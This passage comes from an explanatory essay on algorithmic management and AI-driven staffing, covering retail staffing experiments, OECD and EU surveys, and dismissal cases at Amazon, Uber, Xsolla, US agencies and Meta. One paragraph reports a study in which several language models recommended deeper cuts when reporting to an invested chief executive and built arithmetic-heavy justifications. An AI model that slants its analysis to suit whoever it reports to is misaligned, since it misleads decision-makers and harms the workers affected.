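A system with a quarterly profit target would cut the job. So would one with an annual target, because the shop is still $4,000 ahead at the end of the year. After that it loses $6,000 every quarter. The annual target also discourages correcting the mistake, because rehiring the assistant costs $4,000 more than it brings in during the first year if customers come back as slowly as they left.

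In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when a job has several parts and an employer rewards only the part that is easy to measure, the worker neglects the rest. A school that pays teachers by test scores gets better test scores and perhaps less of everything else. Where the unmeasured parts matter a lot, weak rewards or even a flat salary can work better than strong rewards. Holmström and Milgrom were describing a person with limited effort to divide, which an AI system is not, but their argument also applies if the owners train or judge a system on a short-run figure. The more single-mindedly the system pursues that figure, the more harm results from what the figure leaves out.

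Even an immediate loss of sales can be hard to detect. Suppose a shop's weekly sales average $60,000 but vary by about $6,000 (one standard deviation) for reasons nobody controls, and the shop keeps 40% of sales after paying for the goods. An assistant costs $600 a week, so the job pays for itself if it adds more than $1,500 to weekly sales. If it really adds $1,800, the shop would have to compare about 3,200 weeks with the assistant and 3,200 without to be reasonably sure that the true figure is above $1,500. A chain could get the same answer in 16 weeks by leaving the post empty in 200 shops and filling it in 200 similar ones.

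Noise like this does not in itself favour layoffs, because a system that makes its best guess at the lost sales will sometimes cut too many jobs and sometimes too few. The bias towards layoffs comes from leaving out whatever is hard to measure, which treats it as zero.

A human manager's reluctance to fire people may accidentally correct for this. The accounts understate the cost of a layoff, the manager overestimates it for personal reasons, and the firm ends up with roughly the right headcount. An AI manager with the same accounts but no such reluctance would cut too many jobs. However, it could routinely run the 400-shop comparison, which few human managers have the time or data to do.

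### What happened when shops measured it

Retail is a good place to look for this error because shops keep detailed records of sales and staff hours. *Setting Retail Staffing Levels*, by Fisher, Santiago Gallino and Serguei Netessine, starts from the problem that retailers know what labour costs but struggle to estimate how much it brings in. Most chains set each store's staffing in proportion to its forecast revenue.

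Past records are a misleading guide to how much staff add to sales, because managers schedule more people for days when they expect more customers. Sales and staff therefore rise together whether or not the staff cause the sales. Fisher, Gallino and Netessine avoided this problem by using chance gaps between planned and actual staffing, such as days when somebody failed to turn up. Sales on those days give an estimate of what the missing person would have brought in. The researchers then checked the estimates by changing staffing in a few of a retailer's stores, and the retailer applied the method across the chain.

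Over six months in 168 stores, revenue rose by 4.5%. After the cost of the extra labour, profit rose by the equivalent of nearly $7.4 million a year, or about $44,000 per store. A profit-maximising AI manager with these estimates would have hired, but not in the stores where an extra hour of labour lost money. The stores with the most to gain had high potential demand, nearby competitors and experienced managers.

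Netessine told Knowledge at Wharton that retailers had spent years "cutting, cutting, cutting", so adding staff usually has a big effect. This suggests that human managers had already cut too far, an error an AI manager might also make. It also means a chain that had never cut too far would gain less from adding staff. Retail Dive reported that researchers had found a similar limit, with extra staff paying for themselves only up to a point.

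Other studies of shops found similar results with weaker designs. *Estimating the Impact of Understaffing on Sales and Profitability in Retail Stores* uses a statistical model of customer traffic, sales and labour to estimate that matching staff to traffic would raise profitability by 5.74%. Shortages were worst at peak hours. Zeynep Ton spent four years studying a chain of more than 260 stores and found a direct link between staffing and profitability, according to strategy+business' *How Layoffs Can Hurt Profits*. This link doesn't show how much of the difference in profitability was caused by staffing.

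In a trial at Gap, the clothing retailer, researchers randomly chose 19 of 28 stores in the San Francisco and Chicago areas to change how they scheduled staff. These stores made shift times more regular and gave people the same shifts from week to week. They also offered a core team a soft guarantee of at least 20 hours a week, and let staff swap shifts through an app. Some of the 19 stores got one or two extra people for four hours a day, at times when the researchers' analysis suggested that more staff would raise sales.

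*Doing Well by Doing Good*, the published article on the trial, reports that after nine months sales in the 19 stores were 3.3% higher than they would otherwise have been. The stores used 1.8% less labour, so sales per hour of labour rose by 5.1%. The team's earlier report, *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018), put the increase in median sales at 7%. Neither sales estimate is very precise, because there were only nine comparison stores.

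The trial supports the idea that extra staff at the right hours can be worth paying for and that treating staff better can raise profit, but it does not show that more labour in total is profitable. Equitable Growth, a research organisation that helped fund the trial, summarises the explanation as more effort from workers and less lateness. Williams and colleagues also found that experienced staff were less likely to leave, although overall turnover did not change. The extra staffing cost about $31,200 in all, which a system told to minimise labour cost would not have spent.

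The scheduling software that shops already use ignores the problems that unstable schedules cause, such as misplaced stock or an assistant who doesn't know the products. Williams and colleagues describe a typical system, which forecasts a store's sales from the same week of the previous year, converts the forecast into hours and spreads the hours over the available staff. Retailers track sales closely but often do not measure customers' long-term loyalty. At Gap, changes in customer traffic explained only 30% of the weekly variation in payroll hours. Store managers blamed much of the rest on head office, which changed promotions and deliveries at short notice.

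### Would a newer AI system do better?

Language models can take in information that scheduling software ignores, such as a manager's notes on who is good with customers. *StaffPro* (2025) describes an agent that matches workers to tasks and learns about their skills from written feedback. The tests used simulated workers in teams of up to three, and a language model wrote most of the feedback. The agent chooses who does each job but does not set the size of the workforce, so the paper provides little evidence about labour budgets.

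In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), language models ran the firms in a simulated supply chain, each ordering stock from the next. A buyer should order less when a lot of stock is already on the way, but the models gave too little weight to those deliveries, a mistake that people also make in this kind of game. Staffing has similar delays, since recruits take months to train and the effects of one round of layoffs may not appear before the next budget. An AI manager with the same weakness could cut jobs again because profit had not yet recovered, giving too little weight to the effects still to come.

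An AI system's decisions may also depend on whom it reports to. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested how eight language models decide on cuts to research and marketing, which, like layoffs, save money now but reduce sales later. Five of the models favoured cutting significantly more when they reported to a chief executive with something at stake than when they reported to an auditor. The other three (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and o4-mini, all old models by late 2026) did not. When the researchers graded the written justifications, models reporting to the chief executive relied more on arithmetic, and this pattern held up best under different grading prompts. Because savings are easy to calculate, an executive who wants a cut may get a precise-looking case for it.

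## How software manages workers today

Language models have run businesses only in small trials, but simpler software has directed large numbers of workers for more than a decade. The term "algorithmic management" comes from a 2015 paper by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues on drivers for Uber and Lyft, whose apps assigned them passengers and tracked their ratings. The practice has since spread to warehouses, call centres, shops and hospitals, where most workers are employees and also have a human boss.

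In 2020 Katherine Kellogg, Melissa Valentine and Angèle Christin reviewed the research and described algorithms as a new way for employers to control workers. Employers use algorithms to direct workers by restricting their choices or recommending actions, and to evaluate them by recording and rating what they do. They also use algorithms to discipline workers by rewarding some and replacing others, though replacing a worker does not change the number of jobs.

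### Instructing, monitoring and evaluating

The OECD survey found algorithmic management in 90% of US firms. It covered fifteen uses, grouped into three functions. The percentages for each function are the share of managers whose firms have at least one tool of that kind. The European countries are France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

| Function | Uses | US | Europe | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructing | Allocating schedules; allocating activities; assigning clients; giving task instructions | 90% | 69% | 25% |
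| Monitoring | Completion of work; working time; speed; content or tone of conversations, calls or emails; location; fatigue or alertness; health and safety | 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluating | Setting targets; rewarding good performance; sanctioning poor performance; keeping a leaderboard | 90% | 35% | 11% |

To instruct workers, software needs data on what work is coming and who is available. In a warehouse, it uses the list of orders to decide who collects which items, and shows each worker the next item on a handheld scanner. At the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, an algorithm also tells packers which items to put in which box and in what order. The packers can ignore it, and *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* found that they did so for 5.8% of packages. Sometimes they had information that the algorithm lacked and used it to find a better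 solution, but overall, ignoring the algorithm made packing slower.

Software in Amazon's warehouses tracks how fast each person works. Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, followed online communities of Amazon warehouse workers and interviewed 16 of them, each from a different US warehouse. Workers scan their badge to start, then scan every item and the shelf or bin it goes into. The software records the time between scans and calculates a "rate", the number of tasks completed per hour. Workers in the online groups described 200 items an hour (one every 18 seconds) as the standard for newly hired pickers, who collect items from the shelves, and 420 (about one every nine seconds) as the expectation in peak season.

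A screen at the workstation shows the worker's rate, and managers can follow everyone's rate on their laptops during the shift. Workers who fall short can be disciplined or fired. Some of the workers interviewed learned about the tracking only when a manager told them their rate or a colleague explained it.

Managers also have to intervene when the system fails to register work. Restocking stations, clearing empty containers and training colleagues involve no scanning, so somebody has to enter a code by hand or the system records the time as "time off task". One worker who trained others said that, on the computer, "looking at my time I'm doing nothing".

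*The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes an AI system that evaluated workers at a debt-collection call centre in Asia. The system turned recorded calls into text and flagged mistakes, such as vague information or an insult to the customer. For each mistake, it picked a better script from the company's collection. Employees got a daily email with the faulty passages highlighted and the alternatives beside them. The personnel department still made all decisions on promotion, demotion and dismissal.

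### How common the tools are

American firms use more of these tools and use them more often. More than three-quarters of US managers told the OECD that their firms had ten or more of the fifteen tools. Overall adoption was 81% in France, 78% in Germany and Spain, 76% in Italy and 40% in Japan. Firms outside the US mostly leave evaluation to people. The share with evaluation tools ranged from 27% in Italy to 40% in France among the four European countries, and was lower in Japan. Software that rewards good performance is also more common than software that sanctions poor performance, with OECD averages of 23% and 14%.

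The gap between US firms and those elsewhere is widest for the most intrusive tools. About 55% of US firms monitor the content or tone of staff conversations, calls or emails, against 6% in the European countries and 8% in Japan, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025) by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD. In every country, managers at firms without algorithmic management gave high cost as the main reason for not using it. Outside the US, the second reason was resistance from staff.

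Workers report much less algorithmic management. AIM-WORK, a telephone survey by the European Commission's research service, reached 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries in late 2024 and early 2025. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The survey asked whether automatic systems, with little or no human input, carried out eight tasks that managers usually do.

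| What the automatic system does | Share of EU workers |
|---|---|
| Allocates shifts or working hours | 24% |
| Allocates tasks | 21% |
| Awards points, prizes or stars | 13% |
| Ranks workers against their colleagues | 12% |
| Gives instructions that workers must follow | 10% |
| Can cancel shifts if a worker's rating falls too low | 7% |
| Sets the pace of work | 5% |
| Allocates work according to customer ratings | 4% |

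Use also varies widely by country, with automatic systems allocating tasks to 40% of workers in Poland and 7% in Greece. Monitoring is more common than any of the eight. Employers digitally track the working hours of 37% of EU workers, and 36% carry a card that records when they enter and leave.

The two surveys give such different figures partly because they asked about different things. The OECD counted a firm as a user if it had any one of the fifteen tools, including software that only records data. AIM-WORK treated monitoring separately and counted only systems that act more or less by themselves. A manager can also truthfully report a tool that most of the firm's staff never encounter, and workers may not know how their employer draws up the roster. The AIM-WORK figures are the better guide to how often software makes a manager's decisions without a person, though they are probably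 a little low.

A separate European survey covered people who find work through online platforms, such as freelance software developers and online teachers, a group the other two surveys don't concentrate on. Three-quarters said that platforms tracked their time constantly, and half said that platforms monitored their screens (WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026)).

### Effects on output

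For 15 days in 2019, Alibaba had a machine give half the pickers in a warehouse their lists of items and a person give the other half theirs. Both groups' lists followed the same rule, but *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* reports that the pickers assigned work by the machine rated the allocation as fairer, by about one standard deviation, and picked 15.6% to 17.9% more efficiently. Only 50 workers took part, according to the Olin Blog (2021), published by one researcher's business school, but a second experiment with different workers gave similar results. One explanation the blog suggests is that pickers given a long list by a person may suspect favouritism.

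The call-centre experiment measured the quality of the AI's feedback separately from employees' reaction to being told it came from an AI. For a month, the company randomly assigned 265 new employees to get feedback written by the AI or by experienced managers. It also chose at random whether to tell them the feedback came from the AI or from a manager, regardless of the true source. Every employee made 100 calls a day. The table shows the average amount each employee collected per day, in local currency.

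| Who wrote the feedback | Employees told it was AI | Employees told it was a manager |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 11,212 | 11,882 |
| Managers | 9,994 | 10,489 |

Employees whose feedback came from the AI collected 12.9% more on average than those whose feedback came from managers. From the same number of calls, the AI found about 24 mistakes per email and the managers about 11. But employees who believed that their feedback came from AI collected 5.4% less, whether AI or a manager had written it. In a survey by Tong and colleagues, employees who were told that the feedback came from AI trusted it less and worried more that AI would replace them.

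A company that tells employees their feedback comes from AI would therefore gain less. Employees who knew their feedback came from AI produced 6.9% more than those who knew it came from managers, about half the gain from passing off the AI's feedback as a manager's. The loss from disclosure was smaller among employees who had been there longer, so Tong and colleagues suggest using AI feedback for experienced staff and human feedback for beginners. This goes well beyond their data, since nobody in the experiment had worked there for more than seven months.

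Telling workers that their instructions or feedback came from a machine raised output in the warehouse and lowered it in the call centre. The most likely explanation is that warehouse workers thought a machine handing out lists would have no favourites, while call-centre workers saw a machine that listened to their calls and corrected them as a possible replacement. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), however, describes a 2024 experiment on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, that found no significant difference between AI and human managers in performance, motivation or perceived fairness. People who do short tasks for strangers probably have little loyalty to a human boss and little to lose if a machine takes over.

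These experiments lasted weeks at most, and none of them could show what happens to staff who work under such systems for years.

### Effects on workers

The most detailed figures on workers come from *Computer in Command* (Jensen, Oosterwijk and Nørgaard, 2024), a survey of union members in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, mainly in warehouses and customer service. It scores each workplace from 0, where the worker is certain that the employer uses none of seven forms of algorithmic management, to 1, where the worker is certain that it uses all of them. The table compares the two extremes after adjusting for age, pay, sector and other characteristics. Each outcome also runs from 0 to 1.

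| Outcome | No forms | All forms | Difference | Difference if staff have no influence | Difference if staff have high influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.35 | 0.58 | +0.23 | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Fear of losing the job | 0.14 | 0.33 | +0.19 | +0.15 | +0.19 |
| Workload | 0.39 | 0.56 | +0.17 | +0.14 | +0.07 |
| Autonomy | 0.82 | 0.61 | −0.21 | −0.25 | +0.06 |
| Trust between staff and management | 0.76 | 0.55 | −0.21 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
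| Job satisfaction and motivation | 0.81 | 0.70 | −0.11 | −0.12 | +0.04 |

Where staff have a real say in company decisions and in the choice of new systems, the losses of autonomy, trust and satisfaction disappear. (The small positive figures for those three outcomes in the last column are not statistically different from zero.) Stress, workload and fear of losing the job still rise with algorithmic management. The rises in stress and workload look smaller for these workers, but few people in the sample had that much influence, so the difference could be due to chance. Clear explanations of management decisions also help, though less than influence does.

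The table overstates the typical effect, because only 3% of workers were at the top of the scale and the average score was 0.38. For an average worker, the stress gap is closer to 0.09 than to 0.23. The cause of the stress is also uncertain. A firm under pressure to cut costs may both overload its staff and buy software to monitor them, in which case removing the software would not remove the stress. Among all workers, 38% said that algorithmic management made them more stressed and 35% disagreed. Among those exposed to at least five forms of it, 56% said so and 19% disagreed.

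AIM-WORK found much weaker links. The correlation between stress and automatic direction of work was 0.03, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and the correlation between stress and automatic evaluation was slightly negative. These are simple correlations across every kind of job, from teaching to lorry driving, so they could miss real effects in particular sectors. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found a clearer pattern when they looked at combinations of tools. The 7% of workers whose employers track their location and also direct their work automatically had more stress and less autonomy, as did the 2% subject to every type of monitoring and algorithmic management. The 9% whose employers monitor their computer activity and evaluate them automatically, mostly office staff, were not noticeably worse off.

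This fits the Nordic survey, which deliberately looked where the tools are used most intensively. It suggests that the harm depends heavily on the job and on how many tools the employer combines. *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work* (2026) summarises a review of 39 studies that also linked intensive use to time pressure and stress. Much of the review's evidence came from gig work. *Algorithmic management is becoming more common in the Nordics* (2025), from the Finnish Institute of Occupational Health, attributes the harm more to how firms introduce the systems than to the technology, since workers often get little information about what a system collects and how it reaches its decisions.

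### What managers and unions make of it

In the OECD survey, 60% of managers who use these tools said the tools had improved their decisions, because they had more information, decided faster and had more freedom to decide. Many also said they enjoyed their own jobs more. US managers tended to think the software reduced bias, while European and Japanese managers more often saw no change or an increase. These are the managers' own opinions, and the survey did not check whether their decisions were better.

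Nearly two-thirds of the same managers reported at least one problem with the software. The most common, at 28%, was that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. 27% could not easily follow the software's logic, and 27% thought that it did not adequately protect workers' health. The first two problems would probably be worse in an AI-run firm. A manager who cannot explain a roster can still redo it, but if an AI system also sets the budget, there may be no manager responsible for noticing the mistake.

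Unions draw a harsher conclusion from the same survey. Veronica Nilsson, who heads TUAC, points out that managers themselves worry about workers' health, and calls for regulation and full collective bargaining rights. TUAC also disputes the finding that 63% of firms consult their workers about the tools, because the firms mostly consult managers. Both readings could be right, since software that makes people work faster can improve a manager's figures and also exhaust the staff. Jensen and colleagues describe workload as the other side of productivity.

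Consultation could narrow the gap. The experiment in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) simulated algorithmic management with workers from three German manufacturing firms. Changing the system's design changed both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and members of the works council, the elected body that represents staff in German firms, then discussed which design to adopt and agreed on one that they judged would keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs. The evidence is encouraging but limited, since it comes from three firms in a country with strong consultation rights and rests on the participants' judgement of a simulation.

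### Pace, schedules and supervision, but not the number of jobs

Most of these tools change how fast people work, when they work and who supervises them, but don't set the number of jobs. They can still affect that number indirectly. For example, a warehouse that has to pick 80,000 items a day, with pickers averaging 200 an hour, needs 400 hours of picking, or 50 people on eight-hour shifts. If the software raises the rate by 16%, about the gain at Alibaba, about 43 people can do the work. Whoever sets the staffing budget then decides whether to cut seven jobs or look for more orders. With 16% more orders, the warehouse would still need all 50 people.

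Scheduling software comes closest to deciding how much labour a firm uses. The typical retail system described by Williams and colleagues converts a sales forecast into staff hours, so hours fall when the forecast does. But a person sets the number of hours per dollar of sales, and cutting hours usually means shorter or fewer shifts for the same staff. In the EU, 7% of workers, and 16% of those in Spain, report systems that can cancel shifts when a worker's rating drops. These cancellations also leave headcount unchanged, because the worker loses pay and the shift probably goes to a colleague. However, a worker who loses enough shifts may well quit, so a firm using these systems can lose staff without deciding on any layoffs.

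Supervisors' jobs look more exposed. In the call centre, a manager could review about 110 calls a day, so checking five calls a day for each of the 265 employees would take 12 managers. The AI could do all of that work. It could also review far more calls than the company allowed in the experiment. Checking all 26,500 daily calls would take about 240 managers, more than any firm would hire for the task, so most of the reviewing the AI could do there would be new supervision that replaces nobody. At most 12 jobs are at stake, and this calculation doesn't show whether companies have actually cut managers.

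The Nordic survey found greater fear of job loss among workers under these systems, and Jensen and colleagues found that a large share of those whose performance a computer evaluates believe their employer uses the results to decide on layoffs. Their jobs may really be less secure, or constant measurement may make them feel that way. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues write that digital technology has so far had no major effect on total employment, but a stable total could hide cuts at particular firms.

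An AI system that controlled headcount would probably start with the data these tools already collect, which are least reliable for the people whose work is hardest to measure. Amazon's trainers don't scan items, so their records show them as idle unless someone enters a code by hand. A system that chose layoffs by work rate would cut trainers first, and months later new pickers would work slowly and pack the wrong items because they had not been properly trained.

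## How software dismisses workers

Some employers already use this kind of data to end people's jobs. News reports tend to confuse two practices. In threshold dismissal, the employer sets a minimum standard and software flags each worker who falls below it. Nobody fixes the number of dismissals in advance, and the employer usually still wants the work done. In automated selection, a person has already decided to cut a certain number of jobs, and software scores the staff to help choose who loses their job.

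### From a missed target to a termination notice

Amazon's Baltimore warehouse is a well-documented case of threshold dismissal. Amazon fired about 300 full-time workers there for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018, roughly 10% of the site's workforce, CBS News reported. The figures come from a letter that a lawyer for Amazon sent to the National Labor Relations Board, a US agency that handles labour complaints. The Verge later obtained the letter.

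A new picker might collect 170 items an hour against a target of 200, the standard that workers described in Cheon and Erickson's study. The scanner supplies the rate, so the shortfall is recorded before anyone looks at it. The system then generates a warning. According to KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*, a manager who is satisfied with the worker's explanation can stop the warning from going out. A broken conveyor or a morning spent training a colleague might be a good enough reason. After several warnings, the system dismisses the worker.

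Amazon's lawyer wrote in a letter that the system generates warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". When the letter became public, the company told reporters that it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system fires people. It added that supervisors can override the process and that slow workers get retraining (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Amazon letter shows company uses an automated system to monitor, terminate employees*). Both accounts could be accurate if the software issues a notice unless somebody steps in. The company had reason to stress automation in a labour dispute, where it helps to show that no supervisor could have singled anyone out, and to stress human control in the press. Neither statement gives the number of warnings that supervisors stopped, which would show how much difference their power to intervene made.

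Amazon also said that it changes the target rate only when more than 75% of a site's workers are meeting their goals. Dismissals can push a site past that threshold. Suppose 740 of 1,000 workers meet the target. The site dismisses 20 of the other 260 and hires 20 people, of whom 15 meet it. Now 755 do, so the rule allows Amazon to raise the target, and a worker who was fast enough last year can fall short without slowing down. According to Business Insider, Amazon said that the rate at which it fires warehouse workers had fallen. A count from one site over thirteen months is not enough to check that claim.

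At Baltimore, workers had their best chance to object before the warning went out. Once a worker has a termination notice, they must persuade the company to reverse its decision, and Uber drivers had to go to court for that.

### Drivers locked out by a fraud score

When Uber deactivates a driver, it closes the driver's account and the app stops offering rides. The driver is not an employee, so this is not formally a dismissal, but the driver still loses the income.

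Uber deactivated the drivers in the Amsterdam court cases for suspected fraud rather than slow work. Its systems had detected irregular trips in one case and, in another, software meant to manipulate the driver app. Uber gave the drivers no further explanation and no right of appeal, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). On 14 April 2021 the court ordered the company to reinstate them.

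In a separate group of cases, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three linked judgments in April 2023. One concerned four drivers, three from Britain and one from Portugal, whom Uber had deactivated. The other two, against Uber and its rival Ola, were about drivers' access to their data. European data-protection law restricts significant decisions that software makes alone, so the deactivation case depended on whether a person had really taken part. Uber argued that people had reviewed the decisions, and the lower court agreed. The appeal court found that the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act", in a passage quoted by Fountain Court Chambers (2023), a set of London barristers.

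WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the appeal, helps to explain the finding. Uber's Risk team was supposed to look into a driver's case after a warning and a temporary block. But the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had then contacted the driver and decided on deactivation based on that conversation. A reviewer who never speaks to the driver has only the information the software used, and so has little reason to reach a different decision.

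The court also rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets allowed it to withhold an explanation, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The court counted several of the platforms' decisions as automated, including assigning rides, setting prices, rating drivers and calculating "fraud probability scores". Drivers therefore had a right to information about the logic behind these decisions, and to a real human review if they objected, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands*. Uber did not fully comply, and in October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered it to pay two drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2023) reported.

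The ruling is stronger evidence of rubber-stamping than any news report, because the judges heard Uber's defence and examined the facts. It covers only four drivers, and Uber may have reviewed other cases more carefully. The judges granted the drivers information and a proper review, but did not find that the fraud flags were wrong.

### Choosing whom to lay off

In August 2021 Xsolla, a Russian company that handles payments for video games, used software to choose which workers to dismiss. Its founder and chief executive, Alexander Agapitov, emailed 147 of about 500 employees to say that a "big data team" had found them "non-involved and unproductive". The staff had not known the system existed, according to The Bell's *Top tech company uses AI to fire 30% of workforce*. The system drew on their activity in Jira and Confluence, two programs for managing projects and sharing documents, as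 well as in Gmail, chats and internal dashboards.

Like the scan records of Amazon's trainers, these logs miss work that leaves no digital trace, such as a week spent thinking through a design. Secrecy makes matters worse because employees can't correct a score they don't know about, though it also keeps them from inflating it.

Agapitov told a press conference that he had made the layoffs because the company's growth had dropped below 40%, according to WN Hub's *Xsolla attributed the layoffs to a slowdown in growth*. So a person decided to shrink the firm, and the software supplied the names. According to an interview cited in PocketGamer.biz's *Xsolla lays off 150 staff members, CEO tweet sparks further outrage*, about 60 of the people contacted might keep their jobs. If they all did, Xsolla reversed some 40% of the software's choices. WN Hub reported that a dismissed programmer went to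 court in Perm for reinstatement, back pay and a million roubles in damages.

The US government has used software for layoffs for much longer. More than 25 years ago, the Pentagon developed AutoRIF, named after "reduction in force", the official term for a mass layoff. The program applies the government's layoff rules to personnel data and lists the employees an agency may lay off, without judging who works well. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), set up under President Trump to cut spending and staff, had software developers turn it into a web tool that several officials could use at once. That May, officials still did most federal layoffs by hand, using spreadsheets of seniority, veteran status and performance, according to Allwork.Space's *U.S. Government to Use Software for Rapid Layoffs, 260K Already Gone* (2025), which carries a Reuters report. In the same article,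 Don Moynihan, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, warned that automating bad assumptions makes "the scale of the error" far greater than any individual could manage.

A lawsuit over layoffs at the US health department alleges errors of this kind. On 1 April 2025 the department told about 10,000 employees that they would lose their jobs. Seven of them sued, and all seven allege that their notices gave performance ratings lower than their real ones, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Jackson v. Kennedy*. Five also allege mistakes in the "competitive area", the part of the agency within which employees compete to stay. These entries matter because agencies rank employees for retention partly by performance. In January 2026 the judge let the case go ahead, as Government Executive's *Laid off HHS employees win judge approval to seek class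 action suit* (2026) reported. A court assumes at that stage that the allegations are true, and they have not yet been proved. The suit is about bad records and does not establish that software chose anyone, but a program that ranks people from the same records would repeat the same mistakes more quickly.

### The Meta lawsuit

A lawsuit against Meta, the owner of Facebook, appears to be the first of this kind against a major US company, according to Carrier Management (2026). In April 2026 Meta announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10% of its workforce. Twenty-six of the people selected sued anonymously on 13 July. They claim that Meta scored and ranked employees with AI tools that disadvantaged people who had taken medical, parental or disability leave.

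In *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, Sellers (2026) lists the alleged inputs, including keystrokes, mouse movements, screen content, browser history, messages, and dashboards showing how much each employee used AI. The plaintiffs say Meta did not pause the systems during approved leave, so absent employees' scores fell.

An invented team of four, one of whom has to go, shows how this could happen.

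| Employee | Months at work (out of 6) | Tasks recorded | Tasks per month at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 66 | 11 |
| Ben | 6 | 60 | 10 |
| Carl | 6 | 48 | 8 |
| Dina | 3 | 39 | 13 |

If the company ranks the four workers by total tasks, Dina comes last and loses her job, although she is the fastest. If it ranks them by tasks per month at work, Carl loses his job instead. The company cuts one job either way.

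The example also shows that the two uses of software are vulnerable to different errors. If a fault makes the system record 5% too little for everybody, more people fall below a fixed threshold, but a ranking stays the same. If the fault affects only some people, such as those on leave, a ranking shifts layoffs from others onto them. An AI system could therefore lay off the right number of people and still discriminate in choosing them.

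Meta denies the claim. Linh Doan, a director in its personnel department, said in a court declaration that business leaders made the selections using documented criteria, including job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location and skills, and that AI made none of the decisions. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the plaintiffs also say that performance reviews depended partly on how much employees used AI, and that managers had AI tools to help write them. A manager could choose by past ratings in good faith and still pass on any bias in them. It is not yet known whether that happened at Meta.

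In July, Judge William Orrick refused to halt Meta's layoffs. He found that the plaintiffs had raised "serious questions" but that money could later make up for most of the harm, such as lost health insurance. The exception was the risk of having to leave the country, which four employees on work visas faced. He therefore ordered Meta to explain how it had chosen those four, according to *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*, a summary by the law firm Manatt. On 24 August, he said the evidence so far did not persuade him that the plaintiffs were likely to win. He added that arbitration was probably the better place for their claims (Miller 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*).

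Most American workers have agreed in their contracts to arbitration, a private process that replaces a trial. In arbitration, the plaintiffs can ask for an independent audit of Meta's decisions, but the public may never learn the result. Even a worker who proved that a system discriminates would have "no way of sharing that information with other employees", the lawyer Christine Webber told Reuters (BNN Bloomberg, *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is*, 2026). A more basic difficulty is that the plaintiffs, as Orrick said, "were not in the rooms where it happened". Few lawsuits over AI layoffs have appeared so far, but given these obstacles, that is poor evidence that employers seldom use such tools.

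### How often the software is wrong

Nobody outside these companies can calculate an error rate. The most useful figure would be the share of proposed dismissals that human reviewers reject, but no such figure is public for Amazon, Uber or Xsolla. Alibaba did record how often its packers overrode its packing algorithm. The closest public figure for dismissals is the 60 possible reprieves at Xsolla, which may reflect the public outcry or pleas from managers as well as mistakes in the scores.

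Human review matters most when the behaviour the software looks for is rare. Suppose 100 of a platform's 10,000 drivers are cheating. The software catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the honest drivers, which is 99 people. More than half of the 189 flagged drivers are then innocent. A reviewer who confirms every flag removes more honest drivers than cheats from the platform, yet the company's records show no reversals. A low reversal rate can therefore come from accurate software or from reviewers who don't check.

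People make mistakes in layoffs too. Reuters reported that the US government fired some workers by accident in early 2025 and had to rehire them, at a time when officials did most of the work by hand. Software might well have made fewer such errors. But one wrong rule in software applies to everyone on the list at once, and people may be unable to explain the decision afterwards. Both problems were small at Andon Market, where people checked the model's recommendation to dismiss one worker before acting on it. A company that reviews 8,000 cases in a few weeks has much less time to check each one.

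### Why strict enforcement removes few jobs

The 300 dismissals in Baltimore may have removed fewer than 300 positions, because a warehouse that loses a slow picker still has the orders to fill. Suppose 100 pickers average 200 items an hour, or 20,000 in all, and the warehouse dismisses the ten slowest, who average 150. The remaining 90 pick 18,500 items. Hiring eight people who average 190 once trained brings the total back to just over 20,000, so the warehouse has two fewer positions after dismissing ten people.

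If a picker costs $45,000 a year, those two positions are worth $90,000. The policy pays for itself within a year only if recruiting and training each of the eight newcomers costs less than about $11,000. A profit-maximising AI manager would therefore have much more reason to enforce targets strictly where training is quick and cheap, as it is for many warehouse jobs, than where a newcomer needs a year to learn the work.

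The threat of dismissal might save more labour than the dismissals do. If it made the remaining 90 pickers work 5% faster, the warehouse would need only about three new pickers, for a total of 93. The drawback would be the stress and heavy workload that surveys associate with these systems, and perhaps more people quitting.

The Amazon and Uber cases, like any count of dismissals, are little evidence of how many people the software would employ. The layoffs at Xsolla, Meta and the US government did shrink the workforce, but people chose the size of those cuts. Agapitov made his because growth had slowed, Meta's executives because they were putting more money into AI, and the Trump administration because it wanted a smaller government. Software did not set headcount in any of these cases.

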